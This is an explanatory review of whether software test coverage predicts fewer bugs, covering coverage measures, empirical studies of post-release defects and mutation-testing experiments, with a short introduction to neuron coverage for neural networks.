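# Does test coverage predict safe behaviour? Evidence from software and from neural networks

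## What coverage measures and what it is used to claim

Test coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests runs at least once. If a program has 200 lines and its tests run 150 of them, its line coverage is 75%. Many companies set a minimum coverage for their own code, and aviation regulators require a strict version for the most critical software on an aircraft. Researchers have proposed similar measures for neural networks.

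People want to know whether their tests would find the mistakes in a program. They cannot measure this directly because nobody knows how many mistakes remain unfound, as Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, so they use coverage as a stand-in. A team can compute coverage even when every test passes, a practical advantage that Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) call critical in *Coverage and Its Discontents*. Coverage is useful then because the passing results could mean either that the program is good or that the tests are weak.

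### Faults, failures and oracles

For example, a short function that prices a train ticket might halve the fare for children and students, then take 10 off any fare still above 100.

```
def fare(age, student, price):
    if age < 18 or student:
        price = price / 2
    if price > 100:
        price = price - 10
    return price
```

Suppose the programmer forgets the words "or student". That mistake is a fault, also known as a defect or a bug. If a student then buys a ticket and the function returns the full price, that is a failure, which is wrong behaviour that someone outside the program can see. The fault is there from the start, but the failure doesn't happen until a student buys a ticket. If somebody reports the overcharging after the railway has put the program into service, the fault counts as a post-release defect.

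A test runs the program on a chosen input, and a test suite is a set of tests run together on one system. Each test also needs an oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. It can be an assertion in the test code ("the fare must equal 40"), a label a person gave the input, or a person looking at the output. Some oracles take no effort to build, since a crash is wrong for almost any program, but others are very hard to build. Groce and colleagues remark that the easiest way to check a file system is to compare it with another one that already works. Barr and colleagues also define an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, but concede that nobody has one outside trivial cases.

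### Four ways of counting

Every coverage measure starts from a fixed list of items, which Chen and colleagues call test goals. The score is the fraction of these goals that the test suite meets at least once. Measures differ in their lists. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for people who check aircraft software, sets out the common lists for program code, from weak to strong.

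For statement coverage, the list consists of the program's statements. A single test of the fare function, with a 12-year-old who is not a student and a price of 300, runs every statement. The function halves the price to 150, subtracts 10 and returns 140.

Branch coverage (Hayhurst and colleagues call it decision coverage) requires each decision to come out both true and false. Two tests are enough here, because the 12-year-old makes both decisions true and a 30-year-old non-student with a price of 80 makes both false.

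Path coverage requires the tests to follow every route from the start of the function to its end. Two decisions in a row make four routes, so the suite also needs tests for a 12-year-old with a price of 80 and a 30-year-old with a price of 300. Ten decisions in a row make 1,024 routes, and a loop that can repeat any number of times makes the number of routes unlimited.

None of those four travellers is a student, so a function without the words "or student" would pass all four tests, even with full path coverage and a perfect oracle. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) prevents this by requiring the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The decision "age < 18 or student" has two conditions, so the suite also needs a 30-year-old student with a price of 80. This traveller differs from the 30-year-old non-student only in being a student,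 and the fare drops from 80 to 40.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Fewest tests for the fare function |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | 1 |
| Branch coverage | Make every decision true and false | 2 |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition changes its decision on its own | 3 |
| Path coverage | Follow every route from start to end | 4 |

MC/DC is a compromise between thoroughness and the number of tests. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, and 2ⁿ to try every combination. They cite a count of the logical expressions in five airborne systems, where two expressions had 36 or more conditions. With 36 independent conditions, testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or some 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests.

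### Full coverage of a routine that crashes

A routine that computes an average can be a single line long.

```
def average(total, count):
    return total / count
```

Suppose a function average(total, count) has a single statement, which returns total / count. One test, average(6, 3), correctly returns 2. The function has no branches and only one path, so this test achieves 100% statement, branch and path coverage. The program still crashes when it computes the average of an empty list, because average(0, 0) divides by zero.

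The fault here is a missing check. Coverage tools build their list of test goals from the code that exists, so the list omits code that the programmer should have written but didn't. Adding the missing check would have lowered the program's coverage score. If the programmer had added a line beginning "if count == 0", the same single test would have taken only one of the two branches, and branch coverage would have fallen to 50%.

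Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) describes a function that can return success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The calling code handles the fatal error but treats the recoverable error as success. Tests that produce only success and the fatal error reach 100% coverage. A test that produces the recoverable error would expose the bug but wouldn't raise the score, so anyone pruning the suite by coverage would remove it as redundant.

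Faults of this kind can do great damage. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, became public in 2014. The code sent back as many bytes as the other side claimed to have sent, without checking, so an attacker could read passwords and keys from neighbouring memory. Tests could run the faulty line many times without exposing the flaw. Groce and colleagues examined the code and concluded that test suites able to expose Heartbleed probably had the same statement and branch coverage as suites that could not.

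### From a test to a detected fault

Testers break the way from a test to a detected fault into four steps:

1. **Reach.** The test runs the faulty code.
2. **Infection.** The faulty code puts the program into a wrong internal state: some variable holds a value that it should not hold.
3. **Propagation.** The wrong state carries through to the output or to the program's final state.
4. **Revealing.** The oracle looks at the part that is wrong, and the test fails.

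A fault can escape detection at any of these stages. The test average(6, 3) reaches the division, but the program's state stays correct, so there is no infection. Propagation can fail in a loop like the one in Praphamontripong's (2026) course slides from the University of Virginia, which starts at position 1 of an array instead of position 0. If the loop counts zeros, then on the array 4, 6, 0 the position is wrong as soon as the loop begins, but the program still returns the right count because the skipped element is a 4. On 0, 4, 6 the error propagates, and the program returns 0 instead of 1.

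*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) describes a fault that gets through the first three steps but goes undetected at the last. A subscription program charges 10 units to an account holding 10, leaving a balance of 0, and marks the member as active. A faulty comparison, "less than or equal to zero" instead of "less than zero", then switches the membership off. The test passes because it checks that the charge went through and that the balance is 0, but not whether the membership is active.

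They also measured how often each step happens. They made 43,577 mutants of ten open-source Java projects, each a copy of a program with one small artificial fault, and followed more than 1.1 million test runs that covered the faulty code. In the charting library JFreeChart, 67.7% of these runs had a wrong state when the faulty method finished, about 66% had one at the end of the test, and 39.7% failed. Across the ten projects, the share of runs that failed ranged from 22% to 67%.

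These rates are for single runs. Several tests usually reach the same mutant, so one test may catch a fault that another misses, and some mutants never change what the program does. Still, weak oracles cause a good part of the loss. Du and colleagues estimate that, depending on the project, 18.5% to 89.4% of the mutants that survived all tests had left traces that a stricter check could have caught.

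Coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests execute. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) note in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* that the score does not depend on whether the outputs were correct. A team could delete every assertion from its test suite and the coverage report would not change. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition affects the outcome of its decision, but it does not check the program's output either. Under the aviation guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce, code counts as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirements, but the coverage percentage alone does not show whether anyone did so.

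### Three uses of one number

People use coverage for three different purposes, and each rests on a different claim about the world.

The most modest use of coverage is finding untested parts. A report that marks the lines no test has run shows the programmer where to look. Logic alone supports this use, since a test cannot expose a fault in code that it never runs. The standard example is Apple's "goto fail" bug of 2014, in which a duplicated line made the program skip the step that verifies a server's signature and report success. No test could have run the skipped step, so a coverage report would have shown the gap. Groce and colleagues are cautious even here, because a team might have ignored the gap as awkward to test, and a compiler warning about dead code might have worked as well. They say nobody really knows how often an untested line hides a serious bug. Gaps in coverage can also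 point to weaknesses that coverage cannot detect. The article *Test Coverage*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, quotes the testing specialist Brian Marick as saying that a part of a test suite with detectable weaknesses probably has these others too.

Coverage also guides the choice of new tests. Testers and test-generation programs keep adding inputs that meet coverage goals not yet met. This practice rests on the claim that tests chosen to raise coverage find more faults than tests that take the same effort but are chosen in some other way. Checking this claim requires experiments with known faults. The Google example shows one way the claim can fail, because the test that mattered did not raise the coverage score.

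The most ambitious use of coverage is to certify that a system is good enough. In Zhu and colleagues' formal description, a coverage measure assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a program, its specification and its test suite. A threshold turns that number into a stopping rule, so that testing may end once the score reaches, say, 0.9. Passing the threshold is evidence of safety only if programs whose suites pass it fail less in use. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the exact relationship between such criteria and reliability "remains unclear". Hayhurst and colleagues, writing from the regulators' side, say that nobody had managed to define objective test measures of software quality, and they give this as one reason for the reliance on coverage.

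Evidence for one of these uses is not evidence for another. "Goto fail" shows that a gap in coverage can point to a serious bug, but it gives no reason to trust a program with no gaps. Studies that find little or no correlation between coverage and post-release defects are evidence against using coverage to certify software, but not against using it to find untested code. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) conclude in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* that coverage helps to identify under-tested parts of a program but is a poor quality target.

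### Carrying the measure over to neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from written rules. It consists of many simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), is the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for "pedestrian" in a photograph. The weights start as random numbers. A training algorithm then runs the network on a great many examples, each time comparing the output with the desired one and shifting each weight slightly to reduce the error.

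The code programmers write for a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, and it runs in much the same way for any input. A single photograph can therefore bring statement coverage close to 100%, but testers learn almost nothing from that figure about how the network handles the next photograph. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, so researchers have proposed other measures. One is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation passes some threshold on at least one test input.

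The question is whether a high score on any of these lists is a reason to expect ordinary software or a neural network to behave safely once people depend on it.

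## Coverage and bugs reported after release

The most direct way to check whether coverage predicts bugs is to measure it in many programs at release and count the bugs reported afterwards. Researchers who compared whole projects this way found almost no relation. Those who compared covered with uncovered code mostly found somewhat fewer later bugs in the covered code. Both results are hard to interpret because programmers don't choose at random what to test.

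### A hundred Java projects

In *Code coverage and postrelease defects* (2017), Kochhar, Lo and colleagues studied 100 open-source Java projects of 5,000 to about 238,000 lines. For each project, they chose a release at least six months old, ran the tests that came with it, and measured coverage with a tool that combines line and branch coverage. They then counted the bugs listed against that release in the project's public tracker that developers had closed or resolved. Coverage ranged from 0.1% to 93%, with a mean of about 38%.

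The rank correlation between the projects' coverage and their number of bugs was −0.059. This measure is −1 if ranking the projects by coverage gives exactly the opposite order to ranking them by bugs, +1 if the two orders are identical, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The p-value was 0.559, which means that if coverage and bugs were unrelated, samples of this size would give a correlation at least this far from zero 56% of the time.

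The true correlation could still differ from zero. A rough 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* projects. Here *z* is −0.059 and the standard error is 0.102, so the interval for *z* runs from −0.258 to 0.140, which converts back to a correlation between about −0.25 and 0.14. These projects are therefore consistent with a weak correlation in the expected direction, but not with a strong one such as −0.5. Even at −0.25, coverage would account for only about 6% of the variation in the bug ranking.

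The sample also contains little evidence about high coverage, such as the 90% a company might require. Only 8 of the 100 projects exceeded 75%, and 37 were below 25%.

Project size also complicates the comparison, because larger programs have more bugs and, in this sample, less coverage. Projects with fewer than 10,000 lines averaged 6 bugs and 41% coverage, while projects with more than 100,000 lines averaged 49 bugs and 27% coverage. When Kochhar and colleagues divided bugs by lines of code, the correlation with coverage became slightly positive (0.157) but was still not statistically significant.

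They also tried dividing coverage by cyclomatic complexity, a count that rises with every decision in the code. They reasoned that complex projects take more effort to cover, so the same percentage should count for more in those projects. This adjusted coverage had a correlation of −0.359 with the number of bugs (p = 0.0002), which appears to link higher coverage with fewer bugs.

The negative correlation is probably an effect of project size. A project's total complexity grows with its length, so dividing coverage by complexity gives large projects low scores regardless of their tests, and large projects have more bugs. The correlation would tend to be negative even if the coverage figures were random numbers. Kochhar and colleagues' other calculations support this explanation. When they also divided the number of bugs by lines of code, the correlation became positive (0.175). When they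 looked at small, medium and large projects separately, the negative correlation shrank to −0.143, −0.039 and −0.020, none of them significant.

They then repeated the analysis on the 33,798 individual files and found a rank correlation of −0.023 between line coverage and bugs. This was statistically significant, as even a tiny correlation is with so many files, but it is too small to help identify buggy files. However, the files contained only 841 bugs, so at least 97% of them had none, and a rank correlation can't move far from zero when nearly every file has the same bug count. Simple rates from the same data look rather different.

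| Coverage of the file | Files | Bugs | Bugs per 1,000 files | Bugs per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 20,212 | 588 | 29 | 27 |
| 30% to 60% | 2,734 | 84 | 31 | 22 |
| 60% to 80% | 3,644 | 78 | 21 | 16 |
| 80% or more | 7,208 | 91 | 13 | 14 |

Files with at least 80% coverage had about half as many bugs per line as files with less than 30%, a sizeable difference given the correlation of −0.023. But the rows mix files from different projects, so a handful of well-tested projects with few reported bugs could produce much of the difference.

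Kochhar and colleagues also fitted a regression, which estimates how the number of bugs varies with one factor while the others stay fixed. The factors were complexity, how often programmers had recently changed the file, how many other classes it used, and branch coverage. Each extra percentage point of branch coverage was associated with 0.3% fewer bugs (p = 0.006). This compounds to about 9% fewer bugs for a rise from 50% to 80% coverage, and about 26% fewer for a rise from 0% to 100%. One more change to the file per month was associated with about 7% more bugs, which would take 24 points of coverage to offset.

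The project averages add up to 2,266 bugs, but at most 841 of them appear in the file-level data. Kochhar and colleagues could link a bug to a file only if a developer had mentioned the bug's number when submitting the fix. If careful developers write more tests and also label their fixes, the data will overstate how buggy well-tested files are compared with other files.

### Crashes in Eclipse

Bug trackers depend on people choosing to report bugs. Chioteli, Batas and Spinellis (2020), in *Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?*, used automatic crash reports instead. They studied Eclipse, a popular program for writing software, and chose the release with the most reports (126,026). Each report contains a stack trace, which lists the methods (Java's name for functions) that the program was running when it crashed, with the most recently called at the top.

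Chioteli and colleagues cite earlier research on Eclipse in which developers had fixed 40% of bugs in the method at the top of the stack trace and 90% in one of the top ten methods. They therefore collected the methods that appeared in the top ten of any trace, and matched 9,523 of them with coverage data. They counted a method as unit-tested if its class had its own test class and the tests ran more than 98.3% of the method's lines.

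Of the 589 unit-tested methods, 67 (11.4%) appeared at the top of at least one trace, compared with 1,099 (12.3%) of the other 8,934 methods. The odds ratio is (67/522)/(1,099/7,835), or 0.915, where 1 would mean no difference, and the p-value is 0.278. The tested methods did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference. A rough 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.70 to 1.19, so the data are also consistent with tests cutting the odds of a crash by 30%.

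Chioteli and colleagues compared methods at the exact point of a crash with methods close to one. All 9,523 methods had appeared in crash traces, so the comparison left out the other 95% of Eclipse. If tests had led programmers to remove every dangerous fault from a method, and it no longer appeared in any trace, the comparison would exclude that method, even though this is the best result a test can have.

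Across the whole program, the totals look much worse for testing at first sight. Eclipse has 216,392 methods, and the tests ran at least part of 71,238 of them. Of these covered methods, 6,042 (8.5%) appeared in the top ten places of a crash trace, compared with 3,481 (2.4%) of the 145,154 uncovered methods. Covered methods were therefore about 3.5 times as likely to appear there.

Heavier use could explain this. Tests and users tend to run the same code, such as the code that opens a file or looks up a name, and both may skip a method behind an obscure menu option. A method that runs all day is also far more likely to be running when the program crashes. If users ran covered methods seven times as often as uncovered ones, and testing halved the risk of a crash on each run, covered methods would still appear in traces 3.5 times as often. The totals would be the same if testing had no effect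 and users ran covered methods 3.5 times as often. Telling these cases apart requires data on how often people ran each method.

A method's appearance in a stack trace is also weak evidence that the method is faulty. One general-purpose method that starts other tasks appeared in 4,293 traces, apparently without being faulty. Chioteli and colleagues manually examined the 67 unit-tested methods at the top of traces and found that some only reported a problem that had arisen elsewhere. Others were written to stop when the program reached a state that it should never reach, such as trying to use a setting it had already deleted.

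The rest contained real mistakes. For instance, a method called getPath crashed if it received no element. Several tests had run it with different inputs, but none had run it without an element. The averaging routine that divides by zero has the same weakness, but this program has a very large number of users.

Chioteli and colleagues write that they "have definitely not shown that unit tests fail to reduce crashes", and that it would be unwise to use their findings as an excuse to avoid unit testing. They think it quite likely that the tests exposed many faults before release, so those faults never appeared in the crash reports. They also suggest that developers write tests mainly for complicated code where they expect trouble, and that such code still has more faults than average after testing.

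### Later repairs in covered and uncovered code

A large test suite might belong to a large, popular or well-run project, and any of these could affect the number of bug reports. In *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?* (2016), Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing small pieces of code. They recorded which parts of 49 Java projects the tests covered on 1 December 2014 and counted the bug fixes each part received afterwards. They stopped counting fixes to a part once a programmer changed it for any other reason, because the old tests might no longer apply.

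| Part of the program | Average later fixes if covered | Average later fixes if uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Blocks | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Methods | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Classes | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Covered statements, blocks and methods needed roughly half as many fixes as uncovered ones, with fixes counted per line for anything longer than one line. Covered classes needed more fixes per line than uncovered classes, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). It is also hard to interpret, because Ahmed and colleagues counted a class as covered if the tests ran at least one statement in it, and few classes had no coverage.

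The percentage of code covered predicted later fixes much less well than whether code was tested at all. For statements, blocks and methods, the correlation between coverage and later fixes was only −0.11 to −0.14. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that distinguishing tested from untested code helps a programmer decide what to test next, but that a difference of a few percentage points in coverage means little. Oddly, fully covered classes needed 0.90 fixes per line, against 0.24 for the others. This may be partly because short classes are easier to cover completely, and a single fix raises their rate per line more.

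Ahmed and colleagues used a program to identify bug fixes from developers' descriptions of their changes. When they checked the program, it had found only 43% of the real fixes, and 37% of the changes it labelled as fixes were something else. Errors like these usually make a difference between covered and uncovered code look smaller rather than create one, unless they are more common in one than the other.

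Bach, Andrzejak and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Coverage on Bug Density*, had better records because they studied SAP HANA, a commercial database system with several million lines of code, whose developers link each repair to an entry in a bug tracker. Over one year they took 72 measurements of coverage and collected 16,215 bug fixes. If coverage had no bearing on bugs, covered code that made up 80% of the lines should receive 80% of the fixes. In 70 of the 72 periods, covered code received a smaller share of the fixes than its share of the lines.

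Covered code had 8,348 fixes and uncovered code had 6,171. Bach and colleagues could not place another 1,696 and counted them as covered, which biases the comparison against their conclusion. They say the reduction in fixes per line is not large, but outsiders cannot calculate it because SAP keeps its coverage figures confidential. Covered code received 62% of all the fixes yet had fewer per line, so average coverage must have been above 62%. If it was 70%, for instance, covered lines needed about 30% fewer fixes than the same number of uncovered lines.

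Bach and colleagues counted every bug found after a change had entered the shared code, so not all of these bugs are post-release defects. The count includes customer reports, but also bugs that SAP found through its longer automatic tests and its own use of the database.

A small study of open-source projects points to the same conclusion. Rahman and Ameen (2024), in *How is Testing Related to Single Statement Bugs?*, studied bugs that a programmer can fix by changing one statement. They tried more than 50 Java projects but got proper coverage reports for only about 17. In these projects, they found a correlation of 0.40 between coverage and the share of such bugs in uncovered code.

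The correlation of 0.40 is stronger evidence for coverage than it appears. If tests made no difference, the correlation would be negative, because a project with 90% coverage should have only about 10% of its bugs in the 10% of its code left uncovered. But the sample is only 17 projects, so the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.1 to 0.74.

Some comparisons of this sort don't account for how much code the tests leave uncovered. According to Chioteli and colleagues, Petrić and colleagues (2018) found that unit tests had not covered most of the defective methods in seven open-source systems. That finding alone is weak evidence that testing reduces defects. Tests left two thirds of the methods in Eclipse uncovered, and in a program like that, most defective methods would be uncovered even if testing had no effect.

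Studies inside companies have also found little benefit from coverage. Antinyan and colleagues (2018) worked with the telecommunications company Ericsson and found a negligible fall in defects as coverage rose. In a separate industrial project, Gren and Antinyan (2017) compared only files with full coverage and files with none, which should make any benefit easy to see. Rahman and Ameen report that both studies found little or no correlation, and point out that each covers a single project.

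### How useful tests can leave no correlation

In 2009 Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong studied Microsoft's Windows Vista and a call-centre system from Avaya. Kochhar and colleagues report that the raw correlation between coverage and later defects was slightly negative for the Avaya system. For Vista it was positive, so the better-covered parts tended to have more defects.

Mockus and colleagues used interviews to find out what else might affect the number of defects. After adjusting for how many other functions a piece of code called, how often programmers had changed it, and how many change requests it had received, they concluded that higher coverage goes with fewer defects. Schulte, Fraser and Herbold (2026), in *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction*, report that this 2009 study found no sign of the benefit shrinking at high coverage. Kochhar and colleagues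 describe the effect as very small.

A raw correlation can mislead. Suppose a company sells a program with two modules of equal length, one that takes payments and one that changes the screen colours. The payment code is hard to write and starts with 40 faults, while the colour code starts with 10. The team expects more faults in the payment code, so it writes tests that cover 90% of that code and almost none of the colour code. The tests expose 30 of the payment faults, and the team repairs them.

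Both modules then go on sale with 10 faults each. A researcher who compares them will find no relation between coverage and faults, although testing removed three quarters of the faults in the payment module. Customers take payments every day but rarely change the colours, so after a year they have run into 8 of the payment faults and 2 of the colour faults. The payment module, which has 90% coverage, therefore has four times as many bug reports as the colour module.

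Removing faults before release would normally make covered code look better. This effect doesn't show in the example because the payment code started with more faults and customers use it more.

Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, examined more than 14,000 defects in open-source programs written in C, C++ and Java. The bugs that surfaced after release were concentrated in older code that programmers changed often, and they took longer to fix and needed more complex repairs than bugs found earlier. If teams test this code most, the code with the highest coverage will also have the most bugs after release.

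Bugs can also lead to higher coverage. When engineers at SAP repair a bug, they write a test that reproduces it, so some code has tests only because it failed earlier. A researcher who measures coverage after these tests are added might see well-tested code with a long history of bugs and conclude that the tests had not helped. Bach and colleagues dealt with this by using coverage figures from before the new tests existed.

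Other biases make coverage look better than it is. Bach and colleagues point out that some code is both hard to test and easy to get wrong, such as code that handles running out of memory, so covered code may have fewer bugs partly because it is easier to get right. Ahmed and colleagues raise the possibility that good developers write both more tests and better code. They think it more likely that the tests exposed faults which developers then repaired, but they ran no experiment to separate the two explanations. The halving of later repairs in their data may therefore overstate the tests' effect, just as the near-zero correlation across projects may understate it.

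A buyer who knows only that a program has 85% coverage still can't tell how many bugs to expect, whatever the reason coverage and bugs are not correlated. If teams write the most tests for their riskiest code, a high score is partly a sign of risk. A manager deciding whether to pay for more tests, by contrast, needs to know what those tests would change, and a raw correlation from released software is a poor guide to that.

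Schulte and colleagues have designed a study to answer the manager's question. They published their plan in February 2026, before doing the analysis, so that they could not adjust the method to suit the results. They will draw 20 projects at random from 538 large, established JavaScript and TypeScript projects and trace which code changes introduced bugs. For each change, they will estimate the expected coverage from factors such as the change's complexity, its type and the developer's experience.

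They can then compare changes that have the same expected coverage but different actual coverage. This comes closer to an experiment, provided that they have measured everything that affects both coverage and bugs. They expect higher coverage to reduce the chance of a new bug, but by less when coverage is already high. They also expect that studies without such adjustments have exaggerated the benefit. Their bug data still come from mistakes that somebody noticed and fixed, so a fault in rarely used code may never be counted.

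## Experiments with planted and known faults

Studies of released programs can't show what effect the tests had, because nobody knows how many faults each program had before its tests ran. Experimenters avoid this problem by starting with known faults. They build many test suites for the same program, measure each suite's coverage, and check which faults it detects.

### Mutation testing

Well-documented real faults are scarce, so many experimenters plant artificial ones. A mutation testing tool makes thousands of altered copies of a program, called mutants, for example by changing a constant, reversing a condition or removing a function call. A test suite kills a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it kills.

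One mutant of the train fare function might add 10 to fares above 100 instead of subtracting 10. The test with a 12-year-old and a price of 300 kills it, because the fare comes out at 160 instead of 140. Another mutant might replace "price > 100" with "price >= 100". This makes a difference only if the price is exactly 100 when the function reaches that line. For the five travellers who together gave the function full path coverage and full MC/DC, the price at that line is 150, 80, 40, 300 and 40, so the mutant survives all five tests.

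Some mutants can't be killed by any test. If ages are whole numbers, replacing "age < 18" with "age <= 17" has no effect. Researchers call such copies equivalent mutants and try to leave them out of the score, but no tool can recognise them all.

### 31,000 random suites

Inozemtseva and Holmes ran what was then the largest experiment of this kind, on five Java systems of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. Each system's developers had written between 628 and 7,947 tests. For each system, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests from this set, then 1,000 each of 10, 30, and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the system had enough. They scored the resulting 31,000 suites against about 148,000 mutants.

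The researchers counted a mutant as equivalent if the system's full test suite missed it. This removed up to 35% of a system's mutants, including any in code the developers had never tested. A suite's score therefore measures how close it comes to the developers' full suite, which may itself be weak.

They calculated two scores. The raw score is the share of all remaining mutants that a suite kills. The normalised score counts only mutants in code that the suite runs, so it measures how thoroughly the suite checks that code. If a suite runs code containing half of the mutants and kills 80% of those, its raw score is 40% and its normalised score is 80%.

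They compared coverage with these scores using Kendall's τ. This is the share of all pairs of suites in which the suite with more coverage also has the higher score, minus the share in which it has the lower score. A τ of 0.94 means that the suite with more coverage has the higher score in 97% of pairs.

| System | τ between statement coverage and raw score | τ between statement coverage and normalised score |
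|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (reads and writes Office files) | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure (JavaScript compiler) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (charts) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time (dates and times) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

These figures combine suites of 3 tests with suites of 1,000 or more. A larger suite usually runs more code and kills more mutants, so coverage and the number of mutants killed would rise together even if coverage added no information beyond the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore repeated the calculation among suites of equal size.

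The correlation always fell. It was generally moderate for the raw score (0.4 to 0.7 on their scale) and low for the normalised score (below 0.4). In Joda Time it dropped to almost zero. In Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the type of coverage. These lower correlations are still high enough to be useful.

Random suites of equal size can be very similar, which makes a correlation between coverage and scores hard to find. Apache POI has 1,415 tests, so two random suites of 1,000 share about 707 on average, and their coverage and scores can't differ much.

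The type of coverage made little difference. Statement coverage, decision coverage and a stricter measure related to MC/DC ranked the suites in nearly the same order, with τ of 0.91 or 0.92 between them. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that aviation's MC/DC requirement might therefore add cost without necessarily improving quality. Their data are weak evidence for this, because even the developers' full suites reached only 9% to 70% on the stricter measure, while aviation requires 100%. Some earlier experiments found a benefit only at very high coverage, which few of the random suites reached.

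The normalised score also has a problem, which Gopinath describes in *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015). If tests killed every non-equivalent mutant they reached, every suite would have a normalised score of 100%, whatever its coverage, and the correlation would disappear. Yet coverage would then be an ideal guide, because each newly covered line would expose all the mutants in it. A low correlation with the normalised score is therefore poor evidence against coverage. However, Gopinath goes too far in writing that the correlation drops only for this score, since fixing the suite size also lowered it for the raw score.

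### One suite per project

At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reported a strong correlation in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They argue that a programmer rarely has a thousand suites to choose from, but has one and wants to know if it is good enough. They therefore compared coverage with mutation scores across some 250 open-source Java projects, using one developer-written suite for each.

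For the 232 projects with usable figures for both statement coverage and mutation score, the τ between the two was 0.82. The best-fitting line gave a mutation score of 0.87 times the coverage, so a test suite with 80% coverage would be expected to kill about 70% of the mutants. Neither project size nor complexity improved the prediction. Suite size and project size were too closely correlated to include in the same model, but replacing project size with suite size made no difference for statement coverage.

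Gopinath and colleagues also report an *R*² of 0.94 for a line they forced through zero. For such a line, *R*² measures how much better it predicts mutation scores than a guess of zero for every project. The usual *R*² compares the line with a guess of the average score, which is much harder to beat, so the 0.94 does not mean that coverage accounts for 94% of the variation in mutation scores. The τ of 0.82 does not have this problem.

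Part of the correlation also follows from how mutation scores work, because a test can't kill a mutant in code it never runs. Gopinath and colleagues describe a simple model in which every line has the same number of mutants and a test kills every mutant it reaches, so the mutation score equals the statement coverage. The projects they studied came fairly close to this, which is some evidence that developers' tests check much of what they run. But coverage in those projects ranged from almost none to almost full, and over that range any measure of how much code the tests run would predict the mutation score well.

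Coverage separated barely tested projects from well-tested ones, but it was much less reliable for ranking the well-tested ones, where a certifier would need it most. Among the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage, τ fell to 0.46. It was also only 0.54 for test suites that the program Randoop generated automatically.

### Real faults

All of these results depend on mutants behaving like real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 faults that developers had found and repaired in five Java programs. They reviewed 1,179 repairs and kept only those where they could reproduce the failure and separate the repair from unrelated changes.

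For these faults, they built 480 pairs of test suites. The suites in each pair differed only in one test, which the developers had added or strengthened to expose the fault. This change raised the mutation score in 362 pairs (75%) but statement coverage in only 222 (46%). In the other 258 pairs, the weaker suite already ran every statement that the stronger suite ran, but still missed the fault.

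One of these repairs, in a mathematics library, shows how tests can run faulty code without revealing the fault. The faulty code raised 2π to the power −dim/2, where dim is a whole number. Java drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so for dim = 3 the power was −1 instead of −1.5. A test with dim = 2 runs the same statement and gets the right answer.

The 46% figure probably makes coverage look worse than it is. The developers' suites already covered most of the code in question, and the faults had survived long enough for someone to record a repair. Mistakes that tests caught before the programmer submitted the code never entered the sample.

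Just and colleagues found that 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants, meaning that a test that exposed the fault also killed at least one additional mutant. About another 10% would need new or stronger kinds of mutant to be coupled. For the remaining 17%, they saw no obvious kind of mutant that would help, mostly because the developers had used the wrong algorithm or the repair deleted code. Mutants are therefore a reasonable substitute for most of these faults, but an experiment that uses only mutants leaves out some of the hardest ones.

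In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues then applied the fixed-size method to real faults. They used 231 faults from the same five Java programs and about 70 from four C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 random suites of varying size and 10,000 more at each of 20 fixed sizes. The correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it detected the fault was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when size varied. At a fixed size, it was about 0.05 to 0.20.

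Papadakis and colleagues concluded that suite size explained most of the correlation between mutation score and fault detection. But they also compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to detect 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, the probability of detection was higher by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. The difference in C is very large for a measure thought to be only weakly related to fault detection.

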